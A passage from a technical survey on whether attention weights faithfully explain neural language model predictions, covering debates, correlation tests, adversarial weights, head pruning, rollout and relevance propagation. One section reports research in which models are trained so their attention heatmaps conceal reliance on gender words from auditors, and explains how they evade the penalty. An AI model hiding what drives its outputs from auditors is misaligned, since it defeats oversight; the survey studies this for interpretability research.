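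Researchers also used the weights to audit models for bias. One group trained classifiers to guess a person's occupation from a short biography, then looked at the weights on words such as "she" and "he" to check whether the classifiers relied on gender. Such work depends on the assumption that heavily weighted words are responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace knew of no formal test of it, although one of them had made the same assumption in earlier work.

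### Faithful and plausible explanations

Much of the dispute was about what counts as an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that researchers often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction. Either can occur without the other. For example, a second model trained to imitate human-written justifications will produce convincing ones, but they may not match what the first model computed.

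The difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

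A test of faithfulness has to examine the model itself. People can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. Measuring whether explanations make users better at their work doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's decisions.

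### Attention on top of a recurrent network

Jain and Wallace tested models with a single attention layer, not Transformers. In most of them, a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, produced a vector h_t at each word. The attention layer gave each word a weight α_t, and the classifier computed its prediction ŷ from the weighted sum:

ŷ = σ(θ · Σ_t α_t h_t)

Here θ is a vector of output weights, and for a yes-or-no question σ turns the score into a probability. Each text has only one list of attention weights, whereas a Transformer has a table for every head in every layer. Only one output step follows the attention layer, so one might expect a heatmap to work better here than in a Transformer.

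Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used two such measures, the gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient measures how much a small change to a word would change the output, and they computed it with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when a word is deleted.

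They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of words in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half, and 0.4 if they agree on 70%. The table shows averages for some of the tasks, with a range where the average differed between the two possible answers.

| Task | LSTM: weights against gradients | LSTM: weights against leave-one-out | Simple encoder: weights against gradients |
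|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey or baseball article | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Positive or negative film review | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Across all the tasks, the LSTM's average tau between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. The simple encoder, which processes each word separately before the attention layer combines them, scored between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the mismatch, because its vector at each word can contain information from the whole text, while the heatmap assigns the weight to that one word. Brunner and colleagues' measurements of mixing in BERT raise the same concern about Transformers.

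Kendall's tau compares every pair of words, so a long text full of irrelevant words could lower it. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that the noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two measures agreed with each other more than either did with the weights, by over 0.2 on average, except on one dataset. Jain and Wallace do not treat either measure as the true importance of a word, and they concede that the weights might still correctly identify the few most important words.

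### The same prediction from different weights

Jain and Wallace also argue that if a model would have given the same answer after attending to different words, its attention to the original words can't be the reason for the answer.

Jain and Wallace give the example of a film review that ends by calling the film a waste of time. The classifier gave the review a probability of 0.01 of being positive. The largest attention weight was on "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for that output. They then found weights that concentrate on "was" instead and still give an output of 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights among the words changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

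The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output step gives the vector at "waste" a score θ · h_t of −4.6, and that the vector at "was" has the same score because the LSTM has carried the reviewer's complaint through the text. Any weights on the two words that sum to 1 then give a total of −4.6 and an output of σ(−4.6), or about 0.01. The weights affect the output only to the extent that the vectors they combine have different scores.

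For each text, Jain and Wallace searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. For many texts in most datasets, they found weights close to that maximum, often even when the original weights were concentrated on a single word.

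The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably and very different weights with the same output were hard to find. Jain and Wallace think that a few words strongly indicate diabetes, so the model has to attend to them. Records without the diagnosis had no such words, and changing the weights had little effect on the prediction.

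### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

A few months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the swapping experiment for two reasons. First, the model computes attention weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the network, so a researcher can't treat the weights as a separate, replaceable part. Jain and Wallace never showed that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Second, Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single number, and it would be surprising if it failed.

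The other reason is that attention may provide *an* explanation without providing *the* explanation. If several sets of weights would support a prediction, the model still used one of them, and the existence of the others doesn't make that one false. This is a good argument if one wants a plausible rationale. But Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that someone who wants to know how the inputs led to the output has reason to worry if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction.

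Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assume that a model making similar decisions on similar inputs is reasoning similarly, so its explanations should be similar. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under the second assumption, a critic has to find a whole model that matches the original's predictions but produces different weights.

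Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore proposed four tests and ran them on six of the classification tasks. The table gives F1 scores from two of the tests. F1 combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simple model guided by uniform weights | Simple model guided by LSTM's weights | Simple model guided by adversarial weights |
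|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short film review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same LSTM with every word given equal weight. On AG News, where the task is to tell business stories from world news, its score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. A model that doesn't need its attention layer will give the same answers after someone shuffles the attention weights, so this dataset can't show whether attention explains anything. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets from their remaining tests.

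Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the LSTM eight times with different random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary between ordinary runs. The weights varied widely on records without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable. On the short film review sentences, the weights were surprisingly stable.

**A trained adversary.** They then built the kind of alternative that they had asked for. For each task, they trained a new model to match the original model's predictions while moving its weights away from the original's. The training loss was

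loss = TVD(ŷ_new, ŷ_old) − λ · KL(α_new ‖ α_old)

where TVD is the difference in predicted probability, KL measures how far the new weights are from the old ones, and λ sets how much the distance counts. On all four remaining tasks, they found models that matched the original's F1 score with an average divergence above 0.4, out of a possible 0.69. These results support Jain and Wallace's basic claim. But for most of the tasks, a given distance between the weights cost much more in prediction accuracy than the text-by-text search had suggested. In one review that began "brilliant and moving performances", the search had put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread its weight over several.

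In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, and made it use attention weights fixed in advance. The LSTM's learned weights helped this network on every task, and on diabetes they scored higher (0.753) than the weights the network learned itself (0.699). The adversary's weights scored only 0.503 on diabetes, and on both film review tasks they did worse than uniform weights. On anemia, the adversary's weights scored 0.932, almost the same as the LSTM's 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive cases in the data and to a few telltale words, which kept the adversary's weights closer to the originals. There was also little room for a difference on this task, since uniform weights already scored 0.873.

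The guide test shows that the LSTM's weights tend to be higher on informative words, so they are not arbitrary. But the test measures how useful the weights are to a different model, so it doesn't establish that the LSTM's own prediction depended on those words, which a faithful explanation would have to show.

### Removing weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1, rather than inventing alternative weights, then checked whether the decision changed. This zeroing and rescaling is the same operation as masking a token in a Transformer head. They tested only the weaker claim that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those vectors came from.

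The largest weight mattered more than a randomly chosen one in most cases. When removing only one of the two changed the decision, it was usually the largest. But removing the largest weight left the decision unchanged in more than 85% of texts on all four datasets, even though the attention layer in these models typically weighted ten or fewer sentences. Redundancy may partly explain this, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences, any one of which may be enough to classify the question.

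Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, from the most important down, until the decision changed. An accurate ranking should need few removals. Ranking items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually took fewer removals than ranking them by the weights themselves. For every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without such mixing, the weights did as well as the gradients or better, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for the simple encoder.

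Attention weights seem to describe the attention layer's own inputs better than they describe the words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) offers some support by estimating how much information the vectors at each attention rank carried about the model's output. With an LSTM and additive attention, which scores a match using a small neural network, the highest-ranked vectors tended to carry the most information, even after adversarial training of the kind that Wiegreffe and Pinter used. The ranking became unreliable when the weights were close together. Weights from the scaled dot-product attention used in Transformers matched the information less closely.

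### Models trained to hide what they use

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection was that no trained model had produced the swapped weights. Their own adversary removed part of that objection, and Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, produced a more worrying case. They picked a set of words that an auditor might not want a model to use, such as "he", "she", "Mr." and "Ms.", and added a penalty for attending to them during training:

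penalty = −λ log(1 − total weight on the forbidden words)

The penalty is 0 if these words receive no weight, and it grows without limit as their share approaches 1.

In one test, the model had to tell physicians from surgeons using short biographies. The researchers made gender a useful clue by removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data. An ordinary LSTM classifier gave half its attention to gender words and reached 96.4% accuracy, but only 93.3% when those words were removed from the data. With the penalty, the model put less than 0.1% of its attention on gender words and still reached 96.4%, so it was presumably using gender anyway.

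Three graduate students then looked at 50 examples from each type of model, with words highlighted according to their attention weights. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions but none of the penalised model's. On a scale of 1 to 4 for how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, they gave the penalised model's misleading heatmaps 2.67 and the ordinary model's 3.00. Weights trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored 1.00, because they often put all the attention on one uninformative word. The penalised model's weights were much more plausible because they stayed on words such as "medicine".

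Pruthi and colleagues then studied how the models got around the penalty, using a separate task of identifying gender from Wikipedia biographies. When they set the weights on gender words to zero after training, the LSTM model still got more than 99% of cases right because it had already copied the information to neighbouring positions. The accuracy of a model that applied attention directly to the word embeddings fell to about 50%. During training, that model had kept a tiny weight on the gender words and made their embeddings much larger, so the small weight still carried a strong signal.

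The method also worked on BERT. The researchers blocked most attention between the forbidden words and the rest of the text, so that information had to reach the classification token directly. The largest share of attention that any head gave to gender words fell from 99.7% to below 0.001%, while accuracy on the physician task went from 97.2% to 97.1%. A heatmap therefore can't prove that a model ignores a feature, at least when the people who trained the model had a reason to hide its use. These results don't show that models trained in the ordinary way have misleading weights.

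### Weights without a sign

Attention weights are never negative, but a word can push a prediction in either direction. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a restaurant-style review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classified the review as negative. Raw attention gives both phrases positive importance, so a reader would wrongly conclude that "good service" supported the negative classification.

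To find out how often the input with the largest attention weight works against a model's prediction, Liu and colleagues removed that input and checked whether the model became more confident in its original prediction. They averaged three methods of removal, because a text with part of it missing may confuse a model for unrelated reasons. The most heavily weighted input worked against the prediction in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about images. Two of the four models they studied on the image questions were Transformers.

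Multiplying each weight by its gradient lowered these figures to 2%, 3% and 6%. Using only the sign of the gradient gave 16%, 18% and 27%, so the missing sign explains much of the problem but not all of it. Standard tests of faithfulness had missed the issue because they measure how much inputs matter but not the direction of their effect. Adding layers to the models tended to raise the failure rate.

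Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, work out mathematically what the weights leave out. They analyse a classifier with one layer of multi-head attention and no feed-forward network, in which a special classification token reads the text. For a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding of token t is

α_t W_Vᵀ w + (α_t / √d_k) [w · (v_t − v̄)] W_Kᵀ q

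where w is the vector of output weights, v_t is the token's value, v̄ is the head's weighted average of all the values, and q is the classification token's query. In the first term, a change in the embedding changes the value that the head passes on. In the second, it changes the token's key and therefore its weight, which affects the output only if the token's value differs from the average in a direction that the output step uses.

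Both terms are proportional to α_t, which helps explain why the weights correlate with gradients in simple models. But a heatmap shows only α_t, and the other factors can be negative. Lopardo and colleagues derive a similar formula for LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words from a text and fits a simple linear model to how the prediction changes. If w · v_t is zero, the token's own contribution to the LIME score is zero, whatever its attention weight.

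With several heads, a reader must also decide how to combine their weights into one score per word. Lopardo and colleagues show a sentence for which both the average and the maximum over the heads make "popular" the most important word, a result that differs from those of LIME and every gradient-based method they tried. In a full Transformer, the reader must also combine weights across layers. Lopardo and colleagues' formulas cover only one layer, and they warn that the correlation between weights and gradients may not hold in deeper models.

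### Shifting attention in language models

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the literature that followed the 2019 papers. According to Lopardo and colleagues, it concludes that the answer depends heavily on the task, and that attention in BERT is a fairly reliable guide to grammar. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against asking whether a method is faithful or not, because any explanation simplifies the model and someone can always find a case where it fails. They suggested measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

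Most of the 2019 experiments used recurrent classifiers with a single list of attention weights, so their results might not carry over to current language models. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested several small models that predict the next token, including GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two sizes of LLaMA-3.2. They focused on function words and punctuation, which some researchers think help a model carry information across a sentence.

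They added a constant to the score of every function word and punctuation mark before the softmax, in all heads and layers. Unlike Jain and Wallace, they let the model recompute everything that followed from the change. At the strongest setting, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in the smaller LLaMA, measured at a distance of five tokens. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA did not improve significantly. The larger LLaMA seemed to get worse, but they ran it with only two random seeds. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90, for an overall change of about zero.

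Inserting commas at approximate clause boundaries in GPT-2's input had a clearer effect, lowering the probability of the target word 80 tokens later by 0.007. Inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029, but these were also put in random places, so some of the difference may come from position. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive.

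The intervention raises attention to one class of tokens by the same amount in every head, so it tests a narrow version of the heatmap idea and could miss a single head whose attention to a single token matters a great deal. Geva and colleagues' blocking experiments with GPT-2 show that an answer can depend heavily on one route between tokens. Dangal and Shakya also verified the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of their null results are for much longer distances.

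Their second argument is that a model's loss of attention over distance doesn't predict how well it retrieves facts, but their results across models suggest the opposite. Between 5 and 80 tokens, average attention fell by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in the smaller LLaMA and 82% in OPT-1.3B. When the models had to pick out one name among four in the text at 80 tokens, they ranked the right one first in 10%, 58.5% and 84% of trials respectively, so the model that lost the least attention did best. The better evidence for their claim is that both LLaMA and OPT-1.3B improved at this task as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, even though their attention fell. However, changing the distance also changed the spacing between the competing names.

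### Attention and influence in a number-theory model

A small Transformer trained on mathematics allows a more direct comparison, because the researcher knows which inputs ought to matter. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) studies a model that classifies elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. The model predicts whether a curve has rank 0 (finitely many solutions in fractions) or rank 1 (infinitely many of a particular kind). Its input for each curve is a sequence of 128 numbers. The number at each prime position reflects how many solutions the equation has modulo that prime, and the other numbers follow from these.

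The model has two layers with four heads each and predicts from a classification token, as BERT does. Konda trained it 50 times from different random starts, and it was right on about 99% of test curves. In 198 of the 200 first-layer heads across these runs, the classification token gave more attention to prime positions than to the others. The heatmaps show the general pattern correctly, since the values at prime positions determine the rest.

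Konda applied activation patching to 200 pairs of curves to find which primes matter most. For each pair, Konda copied the vector at one position from the run on the rank 0 curve into the run on the rank 1 curve. For one representative model, the table gives the share of the output difference that this restored and the attention in one first-layer head.

| Position | Share of the difference restored | Attention weight in the head |
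|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

The most influential position, 31, received almost no attention in this head. Position 11 received the most attention of any position in the table but was not among the ten most influential. Three non-prime positions were in the top ten despite receiving negligible attention.

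Some of position 31's influence may pass through a head that the table leaves out, so these figures don't mean that the model ignores that position. Patching a vector captures every route from the position to the answer, including the other three first-layer heads. The effects are also small, and the largest restores only 3.4% of the difference. But across the whole model, the classification token attended most to positions 11 and 13, and an observer who ranked the primes by attention would have put 11 near the top.

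The 50 training runs are also relevant to Wiegreffe and Pinter's demand for a trained model that makes the same predictions with different weights. Every pair of Konda's models agreed on more than 98.8% of the test curves, but the first-layer heads favoured prime positions over other positions by an average factor of about 2 in some models and as much as 50 in others. No one had trained these models to disguise anything, so this much variation can arise from the random starting values alone.

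## Heads that follow grammar in BERT and in a translation model

Konda could check an attention pattern against number theory, which determines which inputs should matter. Linguists have produced a similar reference for English, the Penn Treebank, which records the grammatical structure of sentences from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, including which noun is the object of which verb. If a head's largest weights keep matching these labels, its pattern is unlikely to be arbitrary.

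### Scoring a head on grammar

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested how well each of the 144 heads in the smaller version of BERT follows grammar, with no further training. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's guess at a grammatically related word. They scored each head in both directions, for example from object to verb and from verb to object. BERT splits about 8% of the words in the test data into pieces, so they added up the attention to a word's pieces and averaged the attention from them.

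Some relations are easy to guess from position alone. In "ate the cake", the verb is two words before its object. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best fixed-position rule, such as "always pick the word two places to the left". The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for some of the relations.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed position |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner (such as "the") and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
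| Object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive and its noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun that modifies another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Each figure is the best of 288 candidates (144 heads in two directions), which favours the heads a little. But selection can hardly explain the 47-point gap for objects. No single head did well on grammar as a whole, and for nouns that modify other nouns, the best head did no better than always picking a fixed position. When a word isn't part of the relation a head tracks, the head often puts most of its weight on BERT's separator token.

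Another head links mentions of the same person or thing, such as "she" and an earlier name. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest mention and 69% for a system of hand-written rules. Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier to combine all the heads, weighting each one according to the two words involved. It correctly identified the word that governs each word, such as the verb that governs an object, 77% of the time. A classifier built on a BERT with mostly random weights did much worse, so the result depends on what BERT learned in pretraining.

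### Contacts in folded proteins

Readers may find a grammatical heatmap convincing simply because it matches their intuitions, so it can be plausible without being faithful. Proteins avoid this problem because few people have intuitions about amino acid sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, so two amino acids far apart in the chain can end up touching. Attention patterns can be checked against laboratory measurements of these shapes.

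In *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) studied ESM-1b, a model with 650 million parameters. It was trained much as BERT was, to recover hidden amino acids, and was given no information about protein shapes. They combined each head's attention pattern with its mirror image, because contact between two positions is mutual, and corrected for positions that receive high weights everywhere. Using 20 proteins, they then fitted a logistic regression that estimates the chance that two positions are in contact from the 660 heads' weights for that pair. They tested it on 14,842 other proteins.

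Rao and colleagues compared against Gremlin, an established method that looks for positions that have changed together in related proteins during evolution. For a protein with L amino acids, they took the L highest-scoring pairs at least 24 positions apart and counted how many actually touch.

| Method | Share of predicted pairs that touch (%) |
|---|---|
| Best single head | 29.3 |
| Gremlin, with the sequences used to train ESM-1b | 31.3 |
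| Average of the best 5 heads | 35.0 |
| Average of the best 10 heads | 38.5 |
| Gremlin, with a larger, optimised set of sequences | 39.3 |
| Regression on all heads | 41.1 |

The regression used very few known structures. Fitting it on a single protein gave an average of 35.6% over 100 different choices of protein, with wide variation. Fitting it on Gremlin's predictions, with no measured structures, gave 39.9%. The information about contacts must therefore come almost entirely from the attention weights. The regression relied on 102 heads, whose weights did not all mean the same thing. In one head, a large weight indicated a contact between nearby positions but counted against a contact between distant ones.

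As the model got better at filling in hidden amino acids during training, the predicted contacts became more accurate. This links the attention patterns to the task more closely than a match with grammar labels does, but it is still a correlation, and testing whether a model needs a head requires removing it.

### Removing heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French. They focused on the encoder, which reads the English sentence and has six layers of eight heads. They estimated each head's importance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output score among its components. In each layer, a few heads ranked far above the others.

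The important heads had recognisable roles. Positional heads put their largest weight on a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time, and syntactic heads found a grammatical relation more accurately than always choosing the best fixed position would. One head in the first layer put the most weight on the rarest words in the sentence. Heads that concentrated their weight on one token usually ranked as important. The main exception was the rare-word head, which ranked highest in its layer although its largest weights were low on average.

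Voita and colleagues then multiplied each encoder head's output by an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. For English to Russian, a model with 10 of the 48 encoder heads stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. The specialised heads were the last to be removed, and a subtitle model with 17 heads left still had heads for every role the researchers identified.

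However, the encoder kept training while it lost heads, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the removed heads had done. Voita and colleagues saw this happen when positional heads began to track grammar as well. The experiment therefore measures how few heads an encoder can learn to work with, which may be fewer than the original model used.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads by setting their outputs to zero, without retraining. In an English-to-French model with 96 encoder heads, removing one head at a time changed the BLEU score significantly for only 8 heads, and for half of those the score went up. They then removed heads from the whole model in groups, starting with those they expected to matter least. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and a BERT model that judges whether one sentence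 follows from another could lose 40%, before performance fell sharply. The attention that connects the translation to the source sentence was more fragile, and reducing its last layer to the best single head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a later review, credits Michel and colleagues with showing that the heads with the highest attention weights were not necessarily the most important. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by how sensitive the model's error was to switching each one off, and didn't compare importance with attention weights. The review also lists positional heads among the least important in Voita and colleagues' study, which found them among the most important.

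### Why a grammatical head may not matter

One reason is that several heads can track the same relation, as Voita and colleagues found. Suppose two heads both link a verb to its object, and each adds 2 points to the logit of the correct next word, which leads its nearest rival by 3. Removing one head cuts the lead to 1 and leaves the answer correct, but removing both puts the rival ahead by 1. A researcher who removes heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Kadem and Zheng point out that later parts of a model can also compensate for a missing head.

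A head can also attend to the right word but write something that has little effect on the model's answer. Clark and colleagues scored only where each head attends, not what its OV circuit writes. A model fine-tuned to classify film reviews may keep BERT's object-finding head even though a review's class rarely depends on which noun is the object.

Models also seem to have more heads than they need by the end of training. Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning test throughout the training of a small translation model. In the first two passes through the data, all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep at least 85% of the score. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which roughly one head per hidden feature is enough. The ordinary softmax must still assign weight to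 some tokens in the surplus heads, so these heads attend to irrelevant tokens and produce noisy patterns.

### Tracing attention back to the words

Several of the best grammatical heads are in BERT's layers 7 to 9, where the vector at each position combines information from multiple words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights in later layers back to the input words.

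For each layer, rollout averages the attention patterns of all the heads into one table W. Because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, rollout gives half the weight to that vector:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Here I is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the tables A from the last layer down to the first adds up all the routes from a word to a later position.

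Abnar and Zuidema tested whether a model could choose correctly between a singular and a plural verb after phrases such as "the key to the cabinets", where the verb should agree with "key". The table shows invented attention weights for a two-layer model that makes this choice from a classification token, and it includes only that token and the two nouns. Each cell lists the weights on "key", "cabinets" and the classification token, in that order.

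| Layer and reading position | Attention weights | With the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "key" | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, "cabinets" | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, classification token | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 |
| Layer 2, classification token | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |

Information from "key" can reach the classification token by staying at its own position in layer 1, by passing through "cabinets", or by reaching the classification token in layer 1 and staying there. Multiplying the weights along each route and adding the products gives 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.33. The same calculation for "cabinets" gives 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.23. The layer 2 heatmap gives "cabinets" three times the weight of "key", but rollout ranks "key" higher because the position of "cabinets" had already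 taken in information from "key" in layer 1.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model on this task and measured each word's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" symbol. The rank correlation with importance was 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. But the first layer's weights alone had a correlation of 0.69, so most of rollout's gain came from undoing the mixing in later layers. In a pretrained model fine-tuned on film reviews, they compared both measures with gradients instead, and the correlation was only 0.09 for the last layer's weights and 0.13 for rollout.

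Rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. Averaging the heads also hides specialized heads, since a weight of 0.9 in one of BERT's 12 heads adds only 0.075 to the average. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a model with a causal mask, rollout favours early tokens because more positions can read them. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a competing method, adapted rollout to such a model and tested it on questions about a passage. Rollout scored 23.1 out of 100 for picking out the relevant words, and the new method scored 73.7.

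Researchers still use rollout but make narrower claims about it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a summary of how attention spreads information, not an exact account of how the model's internal vectors change.

### Weights that have no effect

Rollout also counts every weight in full, even if it has no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues, who proved that many sets of weights give the same output on long texts, proposed a correction called effective attention. It removes the part of a head's weights that the value vectors cancel out and keeps the part that changes the output. In the head worked by hand earlier, "Beats" had a weight of 0.665 and a value of zero, so its effective attention is 0, while "Music" and "is" keep their weights of 0.245 and 0.090.

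For BERT, raw and effective attention are identical on texts of up to 64 tokens and become less correlated as texts get longer, so the objection matters less for the grammar of a single sentence than for a long document. Effective weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, which makes them harder to interpret as shares of attention. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues looked only at how a head combines its values. The queries and keys also restrict which weights a head can produce, so the dimension of the key vectors matters.

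### Passing the output score back through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method Voita and colleagues used to rank heads, starts from the score of one output and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. If a neuron adds 4 and 2 to get 6, those inputs receive two-thirds and one-third of its relevance. The total relevance stays the same in every layer, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. Relevance propagation gives a separate map for each output, whereas rollout gives the same map whatever the model's answer. In *In Transformer We Trust?*, Mondal and Jagtap (2026) show a photograph of two dogs where relevance propagation highlights only the dog that matches the chosen label.

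Attention complicates the division of relevance because a head multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the text. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half of the relevance to the weights and half to the values. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as fixed and gives all the relevance to the values.

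*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting the credit for a product equally between its two factors can give inconsistent results. If a model computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, the rule assigns 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the other numbers. If a model computes it as 2 × (3 × 4), the rule assigns 12 to the 2 instead. The explanations differ even though the two models always produce the same output, and setting any of the three numbers to zero lowers that output by 24.

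You et al. also tested the methods on BERT models that classify film reviews. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out.

| Method | Single sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's weaker result on sentences to the softmax step. When a query matches every key equally well, AttnLRP can spread relevance evenly over tokens that contribute almost nothing. Treating the attention weights as fixed helped most in the middle and later layers.

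Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard because it gives low scores to words that repeat each other's information. On another test, which removes many words in order of their scores, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on sentences and worse on full reviews. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed, so it assigns no relevance to the queries and keys. It can therefore show which values contributed to an answer but not why the head attended to them.

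## Two behaviours traced head by head

Relevance propagation with fixed attention weights does not explain why a head attended where it did. For a few behaviours, researchers have found out why by working backwards through the model. They find the heads that change the model's answer, then the earlier heads that determine where those heads attend, and continue until they reach the words of the text. These components and the connections between them make up a circuit. Two standard test cases are continuing text that has already appeared and choosing between two people's names.

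### How an induction head continues repeated text

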